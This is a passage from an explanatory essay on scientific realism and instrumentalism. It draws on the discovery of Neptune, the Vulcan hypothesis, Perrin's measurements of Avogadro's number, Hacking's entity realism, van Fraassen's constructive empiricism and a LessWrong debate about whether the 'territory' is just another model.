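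Both proposals deal well with Laudan's cases, but they give up much of what realists wanted. Dawid and Franzmann describe realist commitment partly as trust that a theory will fit the observations in its domain, and van Fraassen already has that trust. He also accepts that there are patterns among observations. This kind of realism doesn't settle whether dark matter exists, because its claims would hold equally well if dark matter didn't exist.

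### One theory at a time

P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender instead conclude from the base-rate problem that philosophers should stop trying to defend or attack belief in unobserved things in general. These "wholesale" arguments depend on how many theories are true, which nobody knows, whereas a "retail" argument about a particular theory can use what scientists know about its subject.

Suppose the observer of the sealed box learns that the factory put switches in 900 of its 1,000 boxes of this type and tapes that imitate a switch in the other 100. The chance that this box has a switch is then 90%. The model's success in predicting the lamp does not raise that figure, however long it continues, because both kinds of box flash with the same statistics. If the factory had instead put tapes in 900 boxes and switches in 100, the model would predict just as well, but the chance of a switch would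 be 10%.

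## What evidence has turned a useful posit into an accepted thing?

Factory records would help the observer because they are evidence about the box that doesn't come from the lamp. Scientists rarely have records like that, but they have still settled, case by case, whether some unobserved things exist, and nobody now seriously doubts that Neptune or atoms do. Astronomers used Neptune to explain the motion of Uranus before anyone had knowingly seen it, and chemists calculated with atoms for a century while some of them doubted that atoms were real. Astronomers also used much the same reasoning to infer a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

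### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Forty years later the astronomer Alexis Bouvard found that he could fit an orbit to the sightings from before 1781, when observers took Uranus for a star, or to the later ones, but not to both. Either something unseen was pulling on Uranus or the law of gravity was wrong. *That star is not on the map* (Krajnović, 2021) describes how the astronomer Friedrich Bessel tried changing the law in 1823, supposing that Saturn might attract some bodies more strongly than others at the same distance. But the mass Saturn would need to explain the motion of Uranus did not fit its effect on Jupiter, so Bessel gave up the idea. By 1840 he was telling a public audience that the cause was a planet beyond Uranus.

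Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge independently calculated where Neptune should be. Le Verrier presented his prediction on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Krajnović recounts in *The contrivance of Neptune* that on the night of 23 September, Galle read out the positions of stars from the telescope while his colleague Heinrich d'Arrest checked them against a new chart. According to the American Physical Society, they found the planet in less than an hour. It was about one degree, or twice the width of the full Moon, from the position Le Verrier had predicted, and by the next night it had moved.

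*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the discovery of Neptune to explain how a latent variable can become observable. Neptune was latent in every astronomer's model until Galle pointed his telescope at it. A telescope alone was not enough, however, since Galileo had observed Neptune in 1612 without realising it was a planet (NASA).

Le Verrier was wrong about much else. He put Neptune about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, instead of about 30, and estimated its mass at twice the true value. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had described, and that Galle had found it by a happy accident. Most astronomers thought the description was close enough, because it gave roughly the right direction for the decades in which Neptune disturbed Uranus most. Seventeen days after Galle's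 observation, William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton. This gave astronomers a separate way to measure Neptune's mass, because a moon's speed depends on the mass of its planet.

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that their pull left about 38 seconds of arc per century of this motion unexplained, a figure that later astronomers raised to 43. He proposed that one or more unseen bodies circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him and believed him, and astronomers began to call the planet Vulcan. Two American astronomers reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878, but others could not find it, and photographs of later eclipses showed nothing big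 enough to disturb Mercury.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy without a planet. According to his general theory of relativity, the closest point of an orbit moves forward on each circuit by an angle of:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the planet's average distance from the Sun, and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury the angle is 0.1035 seconds of arc. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, which gives a total of 43 seconds of arc, so Vulcan is not needed to explain any of the shift. Einstein had no number to adjust, because scientists had already measured every quantity in the formula.

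### Could anyone have told them apart?

Before Galle looked for Neptune, the argument for its existence had the same form as the later argument for Vulcan. In both cases, a planet strayed from its calculated path, Newton's law had an excellent record, and an unseen body would explain the difference. A new law of gravity was a possible alternative both times. Bessel had tried one for Uranus, and in 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's calculated motion would match observations if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Le Verrier's success with Neptune made Vulcan more credible.

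Neptune pulled Uranus forwards until Uranus overtook it in the early 1820s, and pulled it back afterwards. The errors in Uranus's predicted position therefore changed over the decades in a way that indicated where the unseen planet was. Mercury's discrepancy, by contrast, was a steady drift that a single number describes. A small planet near Mercury could produce it, but so could a heavier one nearer the Sun or a ring of small bodies. Le Verrier could not work out from Mercury's motion alone where observers should look at a given time.

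Vulcan should also have been easier to notice than a faint planet beyond Uranus, because a single planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have been visible during a total eclipse. Le Verrier saw this difficulty and at first preferred a swarm of small bodies as the explanation.

An astronomer in 1860 therefore had good reasons to be less confident about Vulcan than Le Verrier had been about Neptune. These were retail reasons, about two particular orbits and how well people had searched two parts of the sky, and they could not have settled either case without further observations. Nobody in 1860 could have compared Vulcan with general relativity, the explanation that replaced it, because general relativity was then what Stanford calls an unconceived alternative.

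### A century of useful atoms

John Dalton's atomic theory, published in 1808, explained why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight. Water, for example, contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. An oxygen atom therefore weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if a water molecule has one atom of each, but sixteen times as much if it has two atoms of hydrogen. Chemists could not tell which was right by weighing the ingredients. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, treats this as the theory's main problem for the rest of the century, because chemists could not measure some of the quantities it contained.

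In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. Two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen, so water must have two atoms of hydrogen for each atom of oxygen. This gave chemists the ratios between atomic weights, but not the weight of any atom in grams. For that they needed the number of molecules in a known amount of a substance. Physicists now call the number in two grams of hydrogen Avogadro's number, or N.

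The kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, also made wrong predictions. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree at constant pressure than at constant volume, and the theory predicts that the ratio of the two amounts is (n + 2)/n, where n is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. The predicted ratio is 1.67 for hard balls that move without spinning (n = 3) and 1.33 for molecules that also spin about three axes (n = 6), but experimenters measured about 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell said in 1860 that this discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis", and physicists could not explain it properly until they had quantum theory.

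Some scientists used atomic theory without believing that atoms existed. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach regarded it as a mathematical model for reproducing the facts in thought. In a 1904 textbook, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald called the atomic hypothesis "an exceedingly useful aid to instruction and investigation", but warned readers not to confuse the picture with reality. Maddy (2020), in *On the question of realism*, quotes this remark as evidence of the state of the debate just before the decisive experiments. Ostwald did accept some unobserved things, since, as van Fraassen points out, he supported the rival programme of energetics, which postulated kinds of energy that nobody could observe directly.

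### Measuring the jitter

Tiny grains in water never stop jittering, as the botanist Robert Brown reported in the 1820s. One explanation is that water molecules hit each grain unevenly. Between 1877 and 1880, two priests, Delsaulx and Carbonnelle, related the jitter to the internal motions of liquids, as the French physicist Jean Perrin later noted. But they gave no number that an experiment could check.

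Einstein supplied one in 1905. He derived how far a grain drifts along a line, on average, in a given time:

average squared distance = RTt / (3πηaN)

R is a constant from the gas laws, T is the temperature, t is the time, η is the viscosity of the water and a is the radius of the grain. Scientists could measure all of these and the distance, so they could calculate N from the formula. The formula also predicts that a grain will drift only twice as far in four minutes as in one, because its steps go in random directions and partly cancel out. For a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across, Einstein expected a drift of about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute.

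If water were continuous, it would have no molecules to hit the grain. In the formula, this corresponds to letting N grow without limit, which shrinks the predicted drift to zero. The experiment could therefore have counted against atoms, and at first it seemed to, because Victor Henri's results disagreed with the formula. According to the Einstein Papers, Perrin's student Chaudesaigues tested the formula again in 1908 and found excellent agreement.

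Perrin had meanwhile begun with a different experiment, in which he let grains of resin settle in water and counted them under a microscope at several heights. At 5, 35, 65 and 95 thousandths of a millimetre above the bottom, their numbers were in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12, so they fell by about half every 30 thousandths of a millimetre. The density of air at a constant temperature also halves at regular intervals of height, but each interval is about six kilometres. If the grains behave like very large molecules, this distance is inversely proportional to their weight. Six kilometres is 200 million times as long as 30 thousandths of a millimetre, so a grain weighs as much in water as about 200 million molecules of air. Perrin could work out a grain's weight from its size and density, which gives N a value of about 7 × 10²³.

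### Thirteen estimates of one number

By 1913 Perrin had collected thirteen estimates of N, including these:

| What the experimenters studied | Estimate of N |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| Heights of grains in water | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| Drift of grains in water | 6.9 × 10²³ |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 7.5 × 10²³ |
| Light from hot bodies | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| Electric charges on small spheres in a gas | 6.8 × 10²³ |
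| Energy given off by radium | 6.0 × 10²³ |

The modern value of Avogadro's number is 6.02 × 10²³. Most of these estimates are too high, by up to a quarter, but if atomic theory were false, they could have differed from each other by a factor of millions. Suppose that, if there were no atoms, each method would be equally likely to give any of ten powers of ten. The chance of five independent methods all giving the same one would then be 1 in 10,000.

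However, some of the thirteen methods shared an assumption. Both experiments on grains assume that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule. Perrin admitted that nobody could assert this "without hesitation". If it were false, both estimates could be wrong by a similar factor and still agree.

An estimate from radium avoids this assumption and doesn't require watching grains drift in water. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the electrically charged helium atoms that radium emits. A gram of radium emits about 34 billion per second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ in a year. Other experimenters collected the helium and found that a gram's yearly output fills 39 cubic millimetres. N atoms of helium fill 22.4 litres, about 574,000 times as much, so N is about 6.2 × 10²³.

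Scientists can also make estimates agree by looking for mistakes only in those that disagree. Einstein's 1905 doctoral thesis estimated N from the viscosity of sugar solutions as 2.1 × 10²³, and better data doubled that figure. When Perrin's student Bancelin measured viscosities that did not fit the theory, Einstein asked a colleague to check the derivation, and the colleague found an error. The corrected value was 6.56 × 10²³, which the Einstein Papers describe as close to the values from kinetic theory and from the light of hot bodies. Einstein might never have looked for the error if his number had agreed with the others. But the error was in the mathematics, so anyone could confirm it without knowing N.

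### What did Perrin establish?

Perrin's work persuaded most doubters. *Atom's Empirical Eve* (Achinstein 2007) reports that Ostwald changed his mind because of experiments by J. J. Thomson and Perrin, but that the French physicist Pierre Duhem never accepted atoms. In his Nobel lecture, Perrin described the case for atoms as a growing probability that had become a certainty.

The philosopher Penelope Maddy uses this history to argue against W. V. Quine's view that we should believe in whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without. On Quine's view, we should believe in numbers as firmly as in electrons, because physics cannot do without numbers. Maddy replies that being indispensable was not enough for atoms, which were already part of the best theory before Perrin, and that scientists were right to want more evidence. Physicists also treat water as perfectly continuous when they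 calculate how it flows, and nobody takes the success of these calculations as evidence against molecules.

Van Fraassen objects that this gets the history wrong. The atomic theory was in serious trouble in the two decades before Perrin, partly because of the heat ratios, so scientists may have doubted atoms because the theory didn't work well enough. This is fair about those decades, but it doesn't explain why scientists changed their minds. Van Fraassen himself notes that the trouble with the heat ratios was still a main topic at a 1911 conference where Perrin presented his results. Scientists accepted atoms while the theory still made wrong predictions, so something other than correcting them must have persuaded scientists.

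Van Fraassen argues that Perrin completed the kinetic theory without proving that atoms are real. In his view, a good theory must allow scientists to measure each important quantity, and different measurements of the same quantity must agree. The measurements may rely on the theory. For example, we can find the ratio of two masses by hanging them from a cord over a pulley and measuring their acceleration, but we need Newton's laws to calculate the ratio. Such measurements are still informative because their results could disagree. Perrin measured the last quantities that the kinetic theory had left undetermined, and his results agreed. Van Fraassen thinks this settled doubts about whether physics might do better with a rival to atomic theory.

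Perrin gave this reading some support by showing that two formulas for N can be set equal, so that N drops out and only visible quantities remain. His thirteen formulas then become twelve, one of which uses the brightness of the light inside a furnace to predict how fast grains spread through water. Like the rule for the lamp without the switch, these formulas do not mention the hidden things. They also do not explain why furnaces should have anything to do with grains in water.

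Maddy imagines Perrin replying that earlier evidence came only from large collections of molecules, and that he had found a way to study how individual molecules behave. She adds that van Fraassen's way of describing the result makes no difference to what scientists do. Demopoulos (2011) similarly argues that Einstein and Perrin answered what Carnap called an internal question, one that people settle by the ordinary standards of a subject. Van Fraassen is right that Perrin's calculations treated molecules as hard elastic balls, which they aren't, so the measurements could not have confirmed the whole theory. Maddy accepts this, and thinks the measurements confirmed only that matter consists of small particles in random motion.

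Stanford's worry about alternatives that nobody has thought of applies even to this smaller claim. Stanford accepts that dinosaurs existed, because we can study how fossils form today and have no reason to think the process was different in the past. He doubts claims whose only support is that no one can think of a better explanation. Maddy answers that Perrin was testing an old theory in a case where he thought it might fail, not inventing one to explain the jitter. Maxwell, by contrast, believed in the ether because he could not conceive of light crossing space without a medium. This is a real difference, but it doesn't exclude every unconceived alternative. Any alternative would have to explain why so many methods count the same number of particles, and it is hard to see how it could without particles of some kind.

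### If you can spray them

The philosophers Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright proposed a different test in 1983. In their view, called entity realism, we can believe in unobserved things without believing the theories about them. Hacking's reason was that experimenters use some of these things as tools. A friend told him about an experiment that looked for fractions of an electron's charge on a tiny ball of niobium. The experimenters changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

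His main example was an electron gun at Stanford's linear accelerator. Physicists shone polarised laser light on a crystal, which gave off electrons that mostly spun one way, and they could reverse the spin by reversing the polarisation. They fired the electrons at a target to study the weak nuclear force, and found that electrons with one spin scattered slightly more often than those with the other. The physicists were using electrons to produce an effect in something else, not testing whether electrons exist.

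Cartwright argued that we may infer causes even when we distrust the laws that describe them. Her lemon tree was sick, and she suspected that water had collected at the bottom of its barrel. She drilled a hole and foul water ran out. She thought Perrin had likewise inferred a cause from effects he had examined in detail, and that this was safer than inferring a theory's truth from its general success.

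Critics reply that we need a theory to say what an experimenter is manipulating. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated lead oxide in what we now call hydrogen, and it turned into lead. He thought he was adding phlogiston, and the procedure worked whenever he tried it, so by Hacking's test he had good reason to believe in phlogiston. Hacking would say that experimenters need only a few modest beliefs about what a thing can do, and that these survive when theories change. Priestley was manipulating something real, since hydrogen turns the oxide into lead by removing its oxygen, but he was wrong about what it was and what it did. Successful manipulation is therefore good evidence that something with certain effects is there, and weaker evidence that it fits the experimenter's description.

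The test also excludes too much, because manipulation can be strong evidence without being the only kind. In 1846 nobody could do anything to Neptune or use it as a tool. Engineers used its gravity in 1989 to bend the path of the Voyager 2 spacecraft towards Triton, but people had believed in the planet long before then. Hacking accepted the consequence for more distant objects and argued in 1989 against realism about gravitational lenses, which are galaxies and other masses that bend light from behind them. Most astronomers would sooner give up the test than stop believing in the lenses. The test also fits the history of atoms badly. Physicists at IBM moved 35 xenon atoms one by one to spell the company's name in 1989, some eighty years after Perrin's experiments.

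### Evidence from another direction

Scientists accepted that Neptune and atoms exist after finding a new kind of evidence for each. Le Verrier had inferred Neptune from its gravitational pull on Uranus, and Galle then saw the planet's light. For atoms, the earlier evidence was the proportions in which elements combine, and Perrin added counts of grains under a microscope. Either result could easily have gone against the posit. Several people reported seeing the proposed planet Vulcan, but it never passed such a test because other observers couldn't repeat the sightings.

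The evidence that was enough differed from case to case. Astronomers accepted Neptune after repeatable sightings, even though Le Verrier had its distance and mass wrong. Scientists accepted atoms before anyone had seen or moved a single one, because different ways of measuring Avogadro's number gave similar values. Van Fraassen can accept Galle's planet and still withhold belief in Perrin's molecules, since a person close enough to Neptune could see it.

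The observer of the sealed box could look for similar evidence without opening the lid. From the lamp's record, the observer can infer that a switch, if there is one, moves about once every ten seconds. If a microphone on the lid also picks up a click about once every ten seconds, and the lamp tends to become brighter or darker for a while after each click, the observer has two ways to measure the same rate. A box containing only a paper tape would be unlikely to produce this agreement. Someone could build a tape machine that clicked at the right moments, but it would need a part that changed state with each click and altered the lamp's behaviour. Such a part would have most of the properties the observer meant by "switch".

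## Can one rely on a model without believing in what it describes?

An observer without a microphone still has to predict the lamp. The switch model forecasts well, so it makes sense to use it, but using it may not require believing in the switch. The Lutheran theologian Andreas Osiander took this attitude to astronomy in 1543, when he added an unsigned preface to the book in which Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the Earth moves round the Sun. Osiander wrote that the book's hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable" as long as the calculations agreed with what astronomers saw. Psillos thinks Osiander wanted to protect the book from the church, but the reason Osiander gave was that astronomers cannot discover the true causes of the planets' motions.

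Pierre Duhem traced this attitude to the ancient Greeks, who had more than one geometrical model for the same planet's motion. Psillos disagrees. Greek astronomers left the causes of the motions to physicists, and used only models that fit the physics of the time, such as the principle that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. They often relied on a model without asking whether it was true, but they did not conclude that nobody could find out.

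Philosophers use the word "instrumentalism" for several views, and an objection to one often does not apply to the others. The table shows how four of them treat the statement that electrons exist.

| Who holds the view | Is the statement true or false? | Should we believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp Frank | Neither | There is nothing to believe |
| Early positivists influenced by Ernst Mach | True, if it is short for true statements about observations | Yes, in that sense |
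| Bas van Fraassen | One or the other | We may, but science does not require it |
| Kyle Stanford | One or the other | Yes, unless the history of science warns us against it |

The word comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who did not deny that atoms are real. He compared our experiences to mountain tops above a flood, and the objects of science to the submerged slopes that connect them.

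### Tools and abbreviations

Frank, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, held in 1932 that a theory is a set of symbols for predicting future observations from present ones. He thought we could call a theory false only in the sense that "a badly sharpened knife is a false instrument for cutting".

Treating theories as tools, neither true nor false, makes it hard to explain how scientists reason. Psillos borrows an example from Putnam about two lumps of uranium-235, each too small to explode by itself. Suppose people have often put such lumps side by side and nothing has happened. Judging by that record alone, we would not expect an explosion if somebody slammed two of them together. Physicists do expect one, because atomic theory predicts it and many other experiments support atomic theory. That reasoning is easy to follow if the experiments make the theory more likely to be true, which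 they can't do if the theory is only a tool.

Frank could answer that the other experiments showed the tool to be reliable. But those experiments involved other tasks, and a tool that is reliable for one task may be useless for another. A realist can say that success should carry over to the uranium because the same kinds of particles are at work in both cases. Psillos reports that philosophers no longer take Frank's view seriously.

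Mach regarded theories as economical summaries of experience. Some early positivists, who wanted to base all knowledge on observation, concluded that a statement about an unobserved thing is shorthand for a statement about observations. In the box model, "the switch will be at A with probability 0.75" would be shorthand for "the lamp will flash with probability 0.73". Each number can be calculated from the other, so the translation loses no forecasts about the lamp.

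This translation gives the wrong result when somebody opens the box and finds a punched tape. The forecasts were good, so under the translation the statements about the switch were correct, and the observer should go on making them while looking at the tape. A positivist can add to the translation what people would see inside the box, but then it also needs every other observation that might be relevant, including those nobody has thought of yet. Scientists who say something is inside the box don't seem to mean anything so long or so open-ended.

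### Accepting without believing

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism, an anti-realism that avoids both problems. He agrees with realists that "electrons exist" is true or false and means what it appears to mean, but he disagrees with them about what science aims at. Realists think it aims at true theories, and that accepting a theory means believing it is true. Van Fraassen thinks it aims at empirically adequate theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he calls a theory empirically adequate if its claims about observable things and events are true. On his view, accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate.

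Acceptance also includes a commitment. A physicist who accepts the theory of electrons plans experiments with it, tries to explain new results in its terms, and bets that it can explain them. In the laboratory, the physicist talks about electrons just as a believer would. Van Fraassen calls someone who accepts a theory and believes it a "gnostic", and someone who accepts it without believing or disbelieving its claims about unobservable things an "agnostic". Constructive empiricists can be gnostics, as long as they hold that science doesn't require a gnostic's further beliefs.

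Agnostics still take a considerable risk when they believe a theory is empirically adequate, because such a theory has to be right about every observable event, past and future, whether or not anyone observes it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen pointed out that our evidence cannot favour this claim over the weaker one that the theory has been right about everything observed so far. A realist may ask why agnostics who go that far beyond the evidence won't go further. Van Fraassen answered that taking one risk does not oblige anyone to take a bigger one, because it is no principle of knowledge that "one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb".

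Van Fraassen is right that the agnostic's belief is safer than believing the theory is true. If a theory is true, its claims about observable things are true, so it is at least as likely to be empirically adequate as to be true. But it would be safer still to believe only in what people have already observed, so safety does not explain why belief should stop where van Fraassen stops. He argues that belief in empirical adequacy is the weakest attitude that still makes sense of what scientists do. Even that belief may be stronger than necessary. Richard Healey has pointed out that scientists accept theories they know fail for some phenomena, as engineers do when they design bridges with Newton's laws.

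Putnam asked what further reason anyone could want for believing a theory, after finding it reasonable to accept it for all scientific purposes. Even if agnostics and gnostics do the same experiments and give the same explanations, they may differ in what they have to expect when theories are combined. Chemists hold that table salt contains sodium atoms, and physicists hold that hot sodium atoms give off yellow light. Together these claims predict that salt will turn a flame yellow, which it does. Someone who believes both claims has to expect the yellow flame, but someone who believes only that each theory is right about observable things does not, because two such theories can still give a false prediction when combined.

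Van Fraassen can reply that scientists seldom just add two theories together. They usually have to correct one or both, and then they test the result. An agnostic who has accepted both theories also has a practical reason to try combining them. So the agnostic can do the same research as the gnostic, but will sometimes regard the combination as a promising guess when the gnostic regards it as a conclusion.

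Some critics want more guidance about when to accept a theory. The critical essay *Constructive empiricism* says that *The Scientific Image* urged readers to accept theories only as empirically adequate, but did not help them choose which theories to accept in this way. Van Fraassen is deliberately permissive about belief. He thinks people are rational as long as their opinions are consistent, so he does not consider believing in electrons a mistake in itself.

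### From the window to the microscope

Constructive empiricism depends on distinguishing observable things from unobservable ones. For van Fraassen, a thing is observable if people would perceive it with their unaided senses in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons count, because an astronaut near them could see them without a telescope. The switch in the sealed box counts too, although nobody has observed it, because anyone who lifted the lid could see it. An observer who accepts the switch model in van Fraassen's sense therefore has to believe in the switch, and is wrong if the box contains a tape. Van Fraassen's agnosticism would apply only if the "switch" were something like a single atom that jumps between two states.

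Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that the line between observable and unobservable things is arbitrary. We can look at something through air, a window, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and then a powerful one. Each step is small, and none seems to mark the point where we stop seeing the thing and start inferring it. Van Fraassen replied that "observable" is vague in the same way as "bald". Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men clearly are bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, he counted Jupiter's moons as clearly observable and a charged particle in a cloud chamber as clearly unobservable. The particle leaves a trail of droplets, as a jet leaves a trail in the sky, but nobody can get close enough to see the particle itself.

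This reply shows that there is a line, but not why belief should depend on it. A human egg cell, about a tenth of a millimetre across, is just visible to the naked eye, but a red blood cell, less than a tenth as wide, is not. Biologists study both with the same microscopes and have equally good evidence for both. Van Fraassen would let someone believe in the egg cell and stay agnostic about the blood cell merely because the blood cell is too small for the human eye to make out. He accepts that the line depends on the human body, which he treats as a measuring instrument whose limits science can discover. He thinks those limits are relevant to the aim of science if science is a human attempt to account for what humans can experience.

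*Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001) uses the example of light to make agnosticism feel more natural. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box with a lamp that shines into it without lighting the walls. A person looking through a viewing hole sees only blackness. When a lever moves an object into the beam, the object is suddenly bright. So people see lit objects but not the light that crosses the box. Aristotle thought that no such thing crosses it, and that light is a state in which the medium between the eye and the object becomes transparent. Someone who knows that lamps make things visible can therefore still wonder whether light is a thing.

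He similarly suggests thinking of a microscope as a machine that makes new images for us to look at, rather than as a window onto things too small to see. He compares these images to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations". Everyone can see a rainbow and cameras record it, but it moves when the viewer moves, so it isn't an arch standing in a field. A tree's reflection in a lake is also an image, but we know it pictures something real because we can look at the tree and check how it lines up with the reflection. With a microscope, he argues, we can't look at the tiny organism separately, so we only assume that the image matches it.

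The philosopher Paul Teller objected that looking into a microscope doesn't feel like looking at an image. Van Fraassen replied that it does if we project the same picture on a wall. Hacking gave a better argument against agnosticism. Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until the squares are too small to see, and make a metal copy at that size. A microscope then shows the same grid and letters. It would be very strange if the microscope produced a false image that happened to match the drawing. An agnostic can reply that we are assuming the shrinking process kept working below the size we can see. It could have failed there, but the agnostic then needs a second unexplained failure, in the microscope, that exactly compensates for the first.

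Hacking's argument makes it reasonable to trust microscopes, and so to believe in many things that van Fraassen calls unobservable. It doesn't cover everything physicists believe in. Van Fraassen notes that physicists once pictured particles as lasting individual things, but that in later theories even the number of particles can depend on the observer's frame of reference. If so, particles may depend on the observer, as rainbows do, rather than exist independently like very small stones.

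### Do the two sides still disagree?

Stanford's doubts depend on unconceived alternatives, not on what people can see. So they apply to the switch, even though it would be visible, and leave room for belief in many unobservable things. He titled a 2015 article *"Atoms exist" is probably true, and other facts that should not comfort scientific realists*. In it he denies that we can tell in advance which of our theories' central claims later scientists will reject. His warning therefore gives a general reason for caution but often no way to tell which beliefs to give up.

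A view that accepts atoms may not seem much of a rival to realism. Ernest Nagel had already argued in 1961 that the dispute is only "a conflict over preferred modes of speech". One person uses "all metals expand when heated" as a premise, and another uses it as a rule for inferring "it has expanded" from "this metal is hot". Nagel thought asking whether the rule works is hardly different from asking whether the premise is true.

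In 1966 Carnap agreed with Nagel, provided that instrumentalists stopped saying that electrons do not exist. Psillos remarks that this condition requires them to give up the claim that separated them from realists. After Grover Maxwell criticised a related passage, Carnap admitted that he had written it in haste and mixed things up. In a later edition he said instead that we should ask whether to prefer a scientific language with theoretical terms or one without them.

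Howard Stein revived the idea in 1989, arguing that there is "no difference that makes a difference" between an enlightened realism and a sophisticated instrumentalism. Stein's instrumentalist uses theories to represent phenomena and guide research as well as to calculate results. The instrumentalist can adopt any research method that works, so realists have no method that instrumentalists lack. Stein doubted that the realist adds anything by insisting that "electron" also refers to something.

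Psillos replies that it depends on what representing the phenomena includes. If a correct representation has to include the causes of what we observe, Stein's instrumentalist believes in unobserved causes and is therefore a realist. If it includes only observable things, the rest of the theory is again just a calculating device, and the old disagreement returns. Stein might say that a theory represents the structure of the phenomena. Psillos suspects that this leads to the Ramsey sentence. Newman's objection shows that the Ramsey sentence has very little content about unobserved things unless we restrict which relations count.

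Stanford's version comes closer to removing the disagreement between realists and instrumentalists. He compares that disagreement to a nineteenth-century dispute in geology over whether the Earth had changed through sudden catastrophes or slow, steady processes. Instrumentalists expect future theories to differ from ours as deeply as ours differ from past ones, while realists expect the main claims of our best theories to survive with some changes. Psillos answers that the history of science contains both breaks and continuities, so people can always read it either way. He also thinks scientists can learn from past mistakes, which would make deep changes rarer. Psillos calls Stanford's attitude "wait-and-see instrumentalism", a phrase from the philosopher John Earman, and concludes that it is almost the same as a very cautious realism, though he still regards realism and traditional instrumentalism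 as rivals.

Psillos is right about this. Stein shows that the two sides can use the same scientific methods, but their beliefs can still differ. Two people can make the same predictions about the lamp and run the same tests on the box, while one believes the box contains a switch and the other has no opinion. If it contains a tape instead, only the first has a false belief.

### Is the territory one more model?

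Van Fraassen and Stanford both accept that ordinary objects such as lamps exist. A writer called shminux on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, holds the more radical view that people have only observations and models that predict further observations. Some models work so widely that people are tempted to treat them as descriptions of the source of the observations, which they call "reality" or "the territory". Shminux considers the territory another model, useful for some purposes and unhelpful for others. Shminux avoids the words "exist", "real" and "true" because they lead people into arguments, such as whether numbers exist, that make no difference to any prediction.

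Other writers hold milder views of this kind. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, also on LessWrong, argues that comparing beliefs to maps adds unnecessary metaphysical assumptions. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) reproduces a questionnaire for physicists and philosophers. It includes the claim that electrons are real within our models and that it makes no sense to ask whether they exist outside them. The paper labels this "internal realism", a view that Putnam came to hold.

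One of shminux's critics asked why observations have any pattern at all. Most possible sequences have none. If we write each flash as a 1 and each dark second as a 0, fewer than one long sequence in 1,000 has a description at least eleven digits shorter than itself. We would expect patterns if the observations come from something that behaves regularly, and otherwise they look like an enormous coincidence. Shminux answered that without regularity nobody would exist to ask the question, and considers it redundant to say that observations are predictable because they come from a predictable universe.

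The critic then imagined a learning program that receives only random digits. The program runs but never finds a pattern in its inputs, so an observer can exist without having predictable observations. Shminux objected that the program still needs a computer that behaves predictably. It does, but the computer is not among the program's inputs. To explain how the program can exist, shminux has to describe something behind what the program observes, which shminux had treated as optional.

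Shminux has a stronger point about explanation. We cannot predict a single flash just from the claim that there is an external reality. We need a detailed model for that, and we can use the model without making that claim.

### The argument from surprise

Yudkowsky's best-known reply to views of this kind is a story, *The Simple Truth*. A shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold in the morning, and takes one out for each sheep that returns. If the bucket is empty in the evening, the shepherd can go to bed. A visitor named Mark argues that "reality" is just another of the shepherd's beliefs. The shepherd answers that he is sometimes surprised:

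1. He has a simple hypothesis, supported by all the evidence he knows, and it predicts a certain result.
2. He does the experiment and something else happens.
3. Whatever determined the result was therefore different from the hypothesis, which determined only the prediction.

So the shepherd needs both words, "belief" and "reality". Mark replies that anything the shepherd says about reality is still a belief, so only beliefs exist. The shepherd compares this to arguing that since people can only eat with their mouths, there is no food, only mouths. Mark's argument would also show that there are no sheep. He has confused the word "reality", which is part of somebody's model, with what the word stands for.

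Shminux could accept most of this. Surprise requires a prediction and an observation that disagree, and shminux believes in both. The shepherd adds that something determines the observation, which surprise alone does not prove. Even a dreamer can be astonished by what happens next, although the dreamer's own brain produces it. Surprise therefore shows at most that something other than our hypotheses determines what we observe, and its source could still be inside our heads.

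The regularity that shminux's critic pointed to strengthens the argument. Models keep working on new observations, but they sometimes fail, and they fail in the same way for people who did not make them. An outside world explains all of this easily, and it is hard to see what else would. Shminux offers no other explanation and refuses to look for one. This gives us good reason to believe in something outside us, though it does not prove it.

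After two flashes, the box model gives a third flash a probability of 0.79, so the lamp will sometimes stay dark when the observer expects a flash. These surprises are no reason to believe in the switch, because they happen just as often with the punched tape. They remind the observer that something other than the model controls the lamp, but they don't reveal what it is. The shepherd in the story, by contrast, knows what his pebbles stand for because he can see the sheep.

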